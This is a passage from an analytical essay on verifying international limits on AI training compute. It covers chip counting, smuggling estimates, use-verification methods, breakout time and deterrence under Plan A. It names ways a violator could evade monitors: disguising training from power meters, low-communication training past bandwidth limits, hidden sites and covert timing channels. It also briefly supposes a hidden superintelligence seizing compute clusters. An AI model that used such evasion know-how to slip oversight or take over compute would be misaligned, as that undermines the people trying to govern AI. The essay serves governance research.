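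Scher and colleagues would assign the search to member states' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and let the United States and China each verify compliance independently. The agencies would use all of these methods together, which seems sensible because the methods fail for different reasons. A site missing from the electricity records might still appear in a supplier's invoices.

### Why the number of undeclared chips matters more than their share

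Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set their limit for unmonitored sites at 16 H100-equivalents. An absolute number of chips is the right measure for enforcing a training cap, because a run of 10^24 FLOP takes the same number of chips and days whether the world has one million chips or a hundred million. A count that finds 99% of the world's chips can still miss far more than a violator needs.

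The next table shows what different shares of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 amount to. The figures are based on the same speed and utilisation as before.

| Undeclared share | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^24 FLOP | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 0.14 (about 3.5 hours) | 14 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 1.4 | 145 |
| 0.005% | 1,000 | 29 | 2,900 |

If the stock had grown to about 31 million by mid-2026, as extrapolated earlier, the same shares would mean 50% more chips, and the times would fall by about a third. The times in the table apply to a single violator who holds all the undeclared chips and has connected them well. Chips scattered among many owners, or among small sites with slow links, would be much less of a threat.

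Inspectors would have to account for all but about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 99.995% of the stock, to be sure that nobody could secretly complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within a month. For a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, they could miss about 8,000 but would still have to find 99.96%. Because the stock is growing, the share they need to find rises every year.

Under a hardware stock limit on its own, the share of chips that is hidden matters more than the number. Suppose a country may hold two million H100-equivalents and use them as it likes. If it hides another 20,000, it has 1% more computing power than the limit allows, which would hardly change its position. Under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same 20,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in a day and a half. A hardware stock limit can therefore work with a much less complete count of chips than a low training cap can.

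### How many chips could stay hidden

The best-known estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China locate all existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The plan's forecasters estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. Alexander attributes the methods to a supplement on covert projects and gives no range. The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains no figure for this share. The 0.1% in the table above illustrates a nearly perfect count and is not one of the plan's estimates.

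Alexander treats the remaining 1.5% as a share of all existing chips in one place and of China's chips in another, which changes how many could stay hidden. If it is a share of all chips, 300,000 of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would stay hidden. If it is a share of China's roughly two million, China could hide 30,000. The larger stock could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 10 days, while the smaller would need more than three months. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has some 200 million. That is 0.25% of the world's stock, and it would be 1.5% of China's if China held about a sixth of the total.

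On present evidence, 98.5% looks optimistic for the world as a whole, but not unreasonable. Koopmanschap and Barten's million unaccounted-for chips would be about 5% of the stock, and they reached that number without access to private records. Two cooperating governments could examine the records of chip makers and cloud companies, which should considerably reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips. But the last few percent will include any chips that someone has deliberately hidden, so progress on the easy cases may be a poor guide to finding those.

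### What chip smuggling reveals

US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's computing power.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, went missing on the way to buyers outside China, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of sellers and the size of their deals. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected.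 Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's grey-market estimate also draws on the CNAS model.

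The cases that investigators can document from public records are far smaller. In September 2026, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reported what C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, had found in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million had also passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, which would be around 440 chips at the universities' price per chip. Kondi says these numbers almost certainly understate the total, since they include only chips named in the documents. Megaspeed's imports, which she puts at $4.6 billion, are far larger. She found that some of the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but that is not evidence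 of where its chips went.

A treaty could have China's help with enforcement, which the American export controls lack. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal in China, and New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops there that claimed to have them. If China signed a treaty and meant to keep it, it could outlaw unregistered chips, open its customs records and close down that market, which would make smuggling much harder. Chinese authorities could also help locate the chips that smugglers have already brought in, which foreign sales records may still place in Malaysia or Singapore.

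All of this assumes that the state wants to comply. A government that wanted a hidden stock would control the police, the customs service and the national registry, and its cooperation would be partly for show. Private smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips past a foreign government's controls and the manufacturer's checks, and a state that took part could presumably move more. A treaty therefore could not simply rely on each country's reports, and foreign inspectors would need their own access to factories and data centres.

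### Extra problems for a ceiling on chips

A cap on training runs allows the total number of chips to grow, but inspectors still need to know where the chips are. A ceiling on the number of chips adds some work, because inspectors also have to verify production, scrapping and replacement.

A production quota is harder to verify than a complete halt. Inspectors can confirm a halt by checking that the machines are off, but under a quota they have to keep counting wafers, because fabs have spare capacity they could use in secret. China's output is small for now. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, puts it at 1–4% of American output in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. If we take the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents added worldwide in 2025 as a proxy for American output, China made about 130,000 to 520,000 that year. Hiding a tenth of that production would create 13,000 to 52,000 undeclared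 H100-equivalents a year, comparable to the 0.1% case in the table above.

Scrapping creates a similar risk, even if every chip is counted until an inspector has seen it destroyed. If 5% of a stock of 20 million failed each year, owners would write off a million chips a year, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chip smuggling into China. Inspectors would have to match each chip to its registry entry before it was destroyed, and a serial number on the casing wouldn't be enough, because someone could move the casing to a different chip.

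Replacing old chips with new ones combines both difficulties. Suppose a country fills a quota of one million H100-equivalents with H100s and then wants 200,000 new chips, each five times as fast. It would have to destroy all one million old chips to make room. If 2% of them escaped destruction, the country would have 20,000 undeclared H100s, whose black-market value would have risen because the ceiling made chips scarce.

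More efficient chips also weaken the search for hidden sites. Satellite detection becomes reliable at 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. With chips that do four times as much work per watt, a site of that size would have the computing power of 40,000 H100s and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over two months instead of ten.

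## Verifying what chips are used for

A chip count shows how large a model a country could train, but not what it has trained. To enforce a per-run training cap, inspectors also need evidence of what the known chips have been computing (use verification).

Researchers usually assume that a data centre's operator would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. Under that assumption, inspectors can check a small random sample, because they need to catch the operator only once. The harder part is collecting the evidence without exposing the operator's secrets, such as model weights, training methods and customers' conversations. An operator that expects those secrets to be exposed is unlikely to let inspectors in.

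### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design. At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and log a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the original data can recompute but that can't be used to recover the data. The developer would keep the weights and a record of the training data and settings. An inspector who found a hash on a chip could ask for the matching record and repeat parts of the training to check that it would have produced those weights. The record would also show how much compute the run had used.

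Inspectors could look for a forbidden training run by examining a sample of chips. A run of about 10^25 FLOP that finished in a month would occupy roughly 3,800 H100s at full speed, or one in 2,600 of a world stock of 10 million. If each chip logged a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors would need to examine about 6,300 chips a month to have a 90% chance of finding one used in the run. Faster chips make a run of a given size easier to hide. Assuming chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimated that the work would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

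A lower cap on training runs requires many more chip checks. By Shavit's formula, a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a stock of 20 million H100s would require about 1.5 million checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take about 1,500 inspectors, more than five times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency has.

Shavit acknowledged several obstacles. Older chips may lack the security features that stop an owner from replacing the firmware. Owners would have to exempt some chips because weather simulations and some other work leave no model weights to log, and the guarantee would cover only the remaining chips. The sample would be worthless if the inspectors did not know which chips the operator owned.

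### Accounting for chip time

Many later designs rely on devices that inspectors could add to existing data centres. These devices support a process that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of the declaration as they can. The operator passes if the unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

A lower cap on training runs requires verifying a larger share of chip use. At the speed and utilisation of the earlier worked example, 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A site with 10,000 H100s has 3.65 million chip-days a year, so an operator that accounted for 99% of them would still have 36,500 left, enough to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, those 36,500 chip-days would be about an eightieth of the amount needed to exceed it.

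### Network taps and replay

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes taps that send inspectors only hashes of the traffic, while the operator stores the data. The inspectors can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it to check. The operator can put its own tap on the inspectors' device to confirm that only hashes leave the building.

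Cankaya estimates that taps on the lines between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much busier links between racks would cost 0.2–1.5%, and inspectors would probably have to sample that traffic. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The unsolved problems include copper cables, which are much harder to tap than optical fibre, and messages hidden in the timing or spare fields of ordinary traffic.

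Some leaks don't matter if the aim is to prevent training. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out that a hidden channel of a few kilobits per second is too slow for the usual way of training a model across many chips.

A tap records the data going in and out of a group of chips. To check whether the declared work produced that traffic, inspectors can have a second computer repeat randomly chosen computations from the recorded inputs, then compare the results with the recorded outputs. If 3,000 samples all match, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the declared computations are false. The number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

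The results have to match exactly, but chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that an operator could blame these differences for a mismatch or hide messages in them. Software that keeps the order the same removes the differences, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of only about 5%. Cankaya combines taps with replay in MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. A reader commenting on the draft objected that exact replay has been demonstrated for the inference of single models, while a treaty would need it for every training run and every piece of software in a fleet, through every update. This objection seems stronger for training, where developers change their code constantly.

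Secrecy depends on who controls the replay computer. If inspectors control it, they can read the program and judge whether it is training a model, but they also see how the program works. The operator could limit the computer's outgoing connection to one kilobit per second, so that a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to leak. A new training method or a customer's private message could still leak in seconds or minutes.

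If the operator controls the replay computer, the operator's secrets stay safe, but inspectors can check only outward features such as how much data each computation takes in. This may be enough to distinguish training from inference. A model's reply can be reproduced from fixed weights and a prompt of at most a few megabytes. A training step also needs the current state of the training, which is around 10 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. It is not yet known whether a determined government could evade this check.

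Cankaya argues in the MIRI draft that aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to guard against covert development. He would have inspectors collect evidence on individual workloads. His argument also applies to a simple per-run cap, even though total FLOP is what such a cap limits. A data centre that used 10^26 FLOP for training in a year could have carried out one run of that size or a hundred runs of 10^24, and inspectors can't tell which without evidence that connects each workload to a particular model.

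### Bandwidth limits

Large-scale training usually spreads many copies of a model across racks of chips. After each step, every copy has to share its gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust the weights. Copies that answer users' questions, which is called inference, exchange almost no data with each other. Inspectors could therefore let chips within a rack communicate freely but limit the connections between racks, so that inference works but training becomes very slow.

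Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) on traffic between machines, using four Nvidia A100s in two machines. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes per second, while text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of 0.7 MB/s. They estimate that engineers could install the monitoring software in a couple of person-weeks, and it reveals only the volume of traffic. But the operator would control both the software and the machine it runs on, and could easily falsify the reports. A treaty would need separate, physically protected equipment.

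In Plan A, operators would remove the fast network between racks. The ordinary network, which carries prompts and replies, may be only a few times slower, so it would need a limit. Suppose the limit is 10 MB/s per rack and a violator wants to train a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, each update is 1 TB and would take 100,000 seconds to send, or a little over a day, while a training step normally takes about ten seconds.

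Low-communication training avoids much of this delay. Each copy of the model trains alone for many steps and then sends a compressed summary of its changes. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, shared updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold compared with 32-bit numbers. The table shows results for the trillion-parameter model, first with their settings and then with an assumed 500 steps between updates.

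| Training method | Data per exchange | Time to send at 10 MB/s | Computing between exchanges | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 TB | 28 hours | 10 seconds | About 10,000-fold |
| Compressed, every 30 steps | 27 GB | 46 minutes | 5 minutes | About 10-fold |
| Compressed, every 500 steps | 27 GB | 46 minutes | 83 minutes | About 1.5-fold |

The last row is speculative. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used 500 steps in one test, but with an 8-billion-parameter model, two copies and no compression. Their monitor still detected the run, because each exchange produced a burst of 150–200 MB/s. A violator facing a hard limit would spread each exchange over a longer period, which would slow training. Under their stricter limit of 1 MB/s, the slowdown in the middle row would be about 90-fold. That limit might also restrict legitimate users, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip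 rack serving DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 MB/s.

A tenfold slowdown is useful mainly against large training runs. On 100,000 H100s, it would stretch a run of 10^26 FLOP from 29 days to almost ten months, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would still finish in three days. Smaller runs may also avoid the slowdown entirely, because a rack of 72 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, could complete 10^24 FLOP in about five months without sending data outside the rack. Reinforcement learning is another gap, because most of its computation is inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it.

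It is unclear how much low-communication training can achieve at frontier scale. Covenant-72B used only about 20 copies of the model, while a frontier data centre would need thousands, and nobody has compared it with an identical model trained in the ordinary way. Astral Codex Ten gives a figure of 0.1% for the largest decentralised run so far. Taken as a share of the Grok 4 run's compute, that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 0.5% of a 10^26 cap but already half of the 10^24 cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

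### Memory wipes

Inspectors could make secret training even harder by having operators regularly erase each rack's memory and reload only an approved model. A rack used in a forbidden run would then have to download all the changes made to the secret model since training began. For a trillion parameters, these could amount to 1 TB, which takes more than a day to download at 10 MB/s. With daily wipes, the rack would never finish downloading before its memory was erased again, unless the violator could compress the changes heavily.

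To prove a wipe took place, the operator fills the memory with numbers that the inspectors specify, then must immediately read back a random selection of them. If the operator had kept anything else in memory, some of the numbers would be missing. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests on Nvidia H200s and estimates that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of the chips' time. Including the disks, which are much slower, raises the estimate to over 24 hours, so they would have to sit outside the racks. The procedure exposes no secrets, but so far it has worked only in small trials.

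### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to convince a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. An operator could use one to prove that an approved model produced a given reply, without revealing the model's weights or needing a trusted computer to replay the computation.

The drawback is that these proofs take a lot of computation. zkLLM, a proof system for language models, needs about 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving every pass is infeasible, but sampling helps here too. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the declared inference was false. Each proof would take more computation for larger models.

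*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time for a proof from minutes to milliseconds by testing parts of a model's internal activity, but it covers only inference. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs look impractical because of how researchers have tried to build them, and propose combining them with a training plan fixed in advance and observations of network traffic. Their design is for models that use all their weights for every token, so it doesn't cover DeepSeek-R1 and many others. All such proofs cover only declared work. They can't show that a chip did nothing else, so inspectors would still need taps or a similar check for undeclared work.

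### Power meters and on-chip mechanisms

During training, chips compute together, exchange updates and start again, so their power draw rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this pattern at a site whose operator claims to run only inference. The meter detected most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more compute. A day is soon enough to interrupt a run that lasts for months, but 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 14 hours even with the disguise, before the meter could reliably detect it.

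Chips could also provide evidence of how they are used. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the code it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that cloud companies could adapt this technology to inference within two to three years, and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents such a service. The security is not yet good enough for rival states to rely on. Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, accessed protected memory in cloud servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros.

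*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a sturdier design, in which a separate processor sits beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. One of its worked examples counts FLOP across many chips, so it comes closest to measuring what a cap limits. In principle it could report the total without revealing the model. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in under two years, but the idea appears to remain mostly a proposal.

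None of these technical methods is ready to support a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect violators to find ways around both on-chip and off-chip devices until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work are available sooner, though their effectiveness is uncertain. Governments could also let inspectors read the code that runs on the chips. Scher and Thiergart note that more access can make up for immature technology, but code is among the things that companies and states most want to protect.

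### Why a training cap needs a chip count

A training cap appears to avoid the work of controlling hardware, because it leaves everyone free to own chips. The argument that it does not runs as follows:

1. A violator can carry out a forbidden run on any sufficiently large and well-connected group of chips, whether or not it has declared them.
2. Taps, meters, wipes and replay work only where inspectors can install equipment or demand records, which means on chips they know about.
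3. To show that nobody exceeded the cap, inspectors therefore have to verify the use of declared chips and establish that the undeclared ones are too few to matter.
4. A hardware stock limit applies whatever the chips compute, so inspectors need only the count.

Designers of use verification accept that their methods do not cover undeclared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which develops a way to hash data-centre traffic, puts undeclared chips "fully outside of the scope" of its method. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate goal that any full system has to meet. Undeclared chips also limit the benefit of better monitoring. If 0.1% of the world's chips are undeclared, slowing training on the declared chips by more than a thousandfold adds little, because training on the hidden chips would then be faster.

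A stock ceiling requires a more exact count of declared chips than a training cap does. A country with a ceiling of two million H100-equivalents breaks it by holding 2.1 million, while under a training cap the extra 100,000 would be legal as long as inspectors monitored them. But a low training cap is stricter about undeclared chips, because a hidden stock that is tiny compared with the ceiling could complete a forbidden run. Since hidden chips are harder to count than declared ones, needing a less exact count of declared chips doesn't make a training cap much easier to verify.

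A better objection is that a cap may require checks only at large sites. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100s would need eight years for a forbidden run, so inspectors could ignore it. This works as long as small sites can't pool their chips. A hundred such sites have 100,000 H100s, and Scher and Thiergart warn that decentralised training may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that it will. Exempting small sites looks reasonable for a cap near today's frontier, since the largest decentralised run so far falls short of 10^26 FLOP by a factor of 200. The exemption is much harder to defend for a cap of 10^24. Even with a high cap, inspectors need confidence that they have found all the large sites, which amounts to a rough chip count.

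Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors might not need to know where chips are if every chip had a tamper-proof mechanism that enforced the cap on training runs. But for years to come, inspectors would still have to find the millions of chips sold without one.

| Task for inspectors | Hardware stock limit | Per-run training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding undeclared chips | Keep them to a small share of the ceiling | Keep them too few for a forbidden run: about 1,000 H100-equivalents for 10^24 FLOP in a month |
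| Counting declared chips | Exact total, including new and scrapped chips | Location of every chip that needs monitoring; the total may grow |
| Checking what chips compute | Not needed | Needed wherever chips could contribute to a forbidden run |
| Sensitive information at risk | Locations, sales and production records | The same records for monitored chips, and possibly code, weights and user data |
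| Readiness | Inspections and records could begin now, with gaps | Technical methods need years of work; interviews and code access could begin sooner |

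## How fast a violator could break out

A warning from inspectors helps only if other governments still have time to act on it. That time depends on breakout time, the period between a violator's decision to break an agreement and its gaining the forbidden capability. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal used it for the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb.

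AI has no such obvious threshold. A developer that slightly exceeds a training cap may end up with a model no more dangerous than existing ones. If the feared capability is a model of a certain size, a violator may need only days or weeks to train it, but with the same chips it may need years to reach superintelligence, which would also take a great deal of research. A training run of a stated size is easier to analyse because its duration can be calculated.

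### From the decision to a working model

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to acquire chips, prepare the run, train the model and deploy it. Preparing the run means connecting the chips, assembling data and testing the code. A violator can do much of this preparation in advance, especially under a training cap, because the cap still allows its engineers to practise on smaller runs.

Deploying a trained model adds little delay under any limit. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Governments that want to keep a model from existing therefore have to act before training ends. Destroying the data centre later would still limit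 how many copies the violator could run, which matters if the violator wants to use the model for large-scale research.

The limits differ mainly in the time they add to acquisition and training.

| Part of breakout time | Training cap alone | Low ceiling on chips held | Chips and supply chain dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | None, because they are in place | Months if factories keep running, much longer if not | Perhaps a decade or more |
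| Preparing the run | Weeks | Weeks, partly while chips arrive | Longer, because skills and suppliers have gone |
| Training | Days or weeks | Months or years on the permitted chips | Depends on what the violator manages to build |
| Deployment | Days | Days | Days |

The figure of a decade or more is a judgement by Scher and colleagues, without a model behind it. It seems plausible for a country that has to rebuild the industry. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature, though a violator should be faster because it would be repeating a known process. Other governments would also have a good chance of noticing the work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that factories have shut down, and surveillance of industrial construction to find new ones.

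Scher and colleagues leave existing chips in place in their draft treaty. They accept that this may make breakout time too short, but want people to keep the benefits of today's models. They expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough.

### Open and covert breakout

In an open breakout, a state expels the inspectors and seizes its declared chips. It can use its whole stock, but everyone knows at once. In a covert breakout, the state uses undeclared chips, of which it has far fewer, and hopes to finish before anyone finds them. Better detection does almost nothing to prevent an open breakout. Scher and colleagues would respond to an open breakout first with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with other means of disrupting the project.

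A limit on chips slows an open breakout because the state has fewer chips to seize, but it slows a covert one only if inspectors also find the hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that training on that scale could even take place on the seabed, though only under demanding conditions. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building would probably be easier, since the equipment could arrive in normal shipments and the staff would attract no attention.

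### One training run on three stocks of chips

Suppose a state wants to match the Grok 4 training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier examples, this takes about 14.5 million chip-days. Suppose also that preparation takes 30 days and deployment takes 14. Both durations are guesses, but they matter only when training is fast.

The largest stock in the table, two million H100-equivalents, is roughly what China has now and could keep under a training cap alone. The two smaller stocks represent a tight ceiling on chips and a near-total ban. The last column adds 130,000 chips a year, the low end of the earlier estimate of China's output in 2025, and assumes that deliveries start when training does.

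| Chips at the start (H100-equivalents) | Training time on those chips | Breakout time | Breakout time with new production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 7 days | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 4 years | 10 months |

Cutting the stock from two million chips to 10,000 lengthens breakout time from weeks to years, but only if the factories also stop producing chips. With even modest production, breakout takes ten months, only about a month less than if the state started with no chips. These figures understate the time needed because they assume each chip is used as soon as it leaves the factory, while installation usually takes some months. Still, a limit on chips held gives much less protection than it appears to if the country keeps factories that can replenish the stock.

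By the same arithmetic, a breakout at a hidden site of 100,000 chips would take six months, whatever the state had declared. It would take about two months if one violator held all of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, and could connect them well.

### Compute overhang

A training cap does not stop companies from buying chips, so the hardware available for a forbidden run grows while the cap lasts. The result is compute overhang, meaning idle or diverted capacity that would allow a sudden jump in training scale once the cap ends or someone breaks it. If the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 18 times as large at the end of a three-year cap as at the start. A developer with a constant share of that stock could then complete in eight days a run that would have taken 145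 days when the cap began.

The argument assumes that chip production would continue under the cap, which is likely if companies can still earn money by serving existing models. It also assumes that owners could switch the chips to training. This is true of most current chips, although removing the fast connections between racks would add some delay. Finally, it assumes that the cap is what prevents larger runs, which is less certain because developers might also run short of data or money.

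Even if inference for paying customers occupies many of the extra chips, a company could still have many others to train on. Moving the customers' chips to training would lose it revenue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical model of a pause between two rival countries, includes this conflict by having customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips. In the model, a developer at full speed uses only 45% of its compute for customers, so it could keep serving them and still have more than half of a growing stock for research.

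The reply is more convincing for companies than for governments. A company has to weigh a larger model against the customers it would lose. A government planning a breakout could ration AI services for a while, as governments have rationed fuel in wartime. A state with two million chips could use a tenth of them to complete the Grok 4 run in about ten weeks, leaving its citizens with 90% of their AI capacity.

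In Gan's model, an agreement weakens over time even if nobody cheats, because compute doubles every six months. One country is six months ahead when both stop. If the follower secretly resumes immediately, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer. If it waits a year before resuming, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months, even though the capability gap is the same.

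These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. In the main example, the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting on schedule, so cheating would be decisive only if the follower could exploit a temporary lead. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. A ceiling that held compute constant would stop this particular erosion, which is an advantage of limiting hardware.

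Plan A, the proposed US–China deal, would create a much larger overhang. The two governments would jointly raise a ceiling on capabilities, rather than simply cap training runs, while the stock of chips kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's figures that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year without the extra chips would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

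### Deterrence in place of delay

To deal with such short breakout times, Plan A relies on a threat that the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

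The violator would have the chips it needed but would expect to lose them before it finished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, examines a looser version in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It concludes that they must be able to spot and sabotage a dangerous project before the rival running it gains a decisive advantage. The team doubts that this standoff would be stable and thinks making it work might require nearly as much cooperation as a treaty.

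Recent events show that an enemy can reach data centres. During the 2026 conflict in the Gulf, Iran struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. The damage was moderate, but it extensively disrupted banks and consumer services. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes such buildings as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. Moderate damage might not stop a training run, though. These strikes also took place during a war, so we can infer little from them about whether China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres in peacetime.

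Forethought sees three difficulties. If detection took a few days, the violator might finish, or copy the model's weights to another site, before the other country bombed the buildings. The violator might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or prepared to defend the buildings. Forethought worries most that the other country might decide not to strike.

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects an attack in return. Here the same fear would protect the violator. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own. China might also end up relatively weaker, because both countries keep some chips in storage under the plan. Forethought puts the American advantage at less than two to one before the destruction and ten to one after it. To prevent rapid rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip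 factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy.

Barnett is more optimistic about political will, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI projects would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That may be true when they sign, but it is less convincing ten years later, under new leaders who have seen no disaster and whose economies depend on the chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, adds that the plan details how each side could destroy the other's compute but has almost no procedures for making decisions. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy.

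### The dispute over dismantling the supply chain

Soon after *AI 2040* came out in July 2026, a critic asked why countries willing to sign such a deal would not go further and destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), along with the equipment for making those machines. They could also disperse the engineers. Governments would then only have to watch for new factories, which the critic thought would be much easier than controlling research on algorithms.

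Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make a covert project more valuable. In the scenario, 100,000 hidden chips would be 0.05% of the world's stock in early 2029 and would give their owner little advantage. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the owner of those 100,000 could have the most powerful AI project in the world. Kokotajlo imagined such a project spending the 2030s making its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while negotiations over restarting AI dragged on. By 2040 it might be a few years from automating AI research.

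The critic was not persuaded, and put the chance that spies would expose such a project at over 70%. The critic expected that countries that had blown up their own lithography machines would then bomb it. The critic also argued that the hidden chips would wear out after about five years, with no replacements, and that a secret superintelligence would find few computers or robots to take over, whereas under Plan A it could move onto enormous existing clusters. Another participant objected that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit but still be tempted to cheat, because each could gain by secretly exceeding it.

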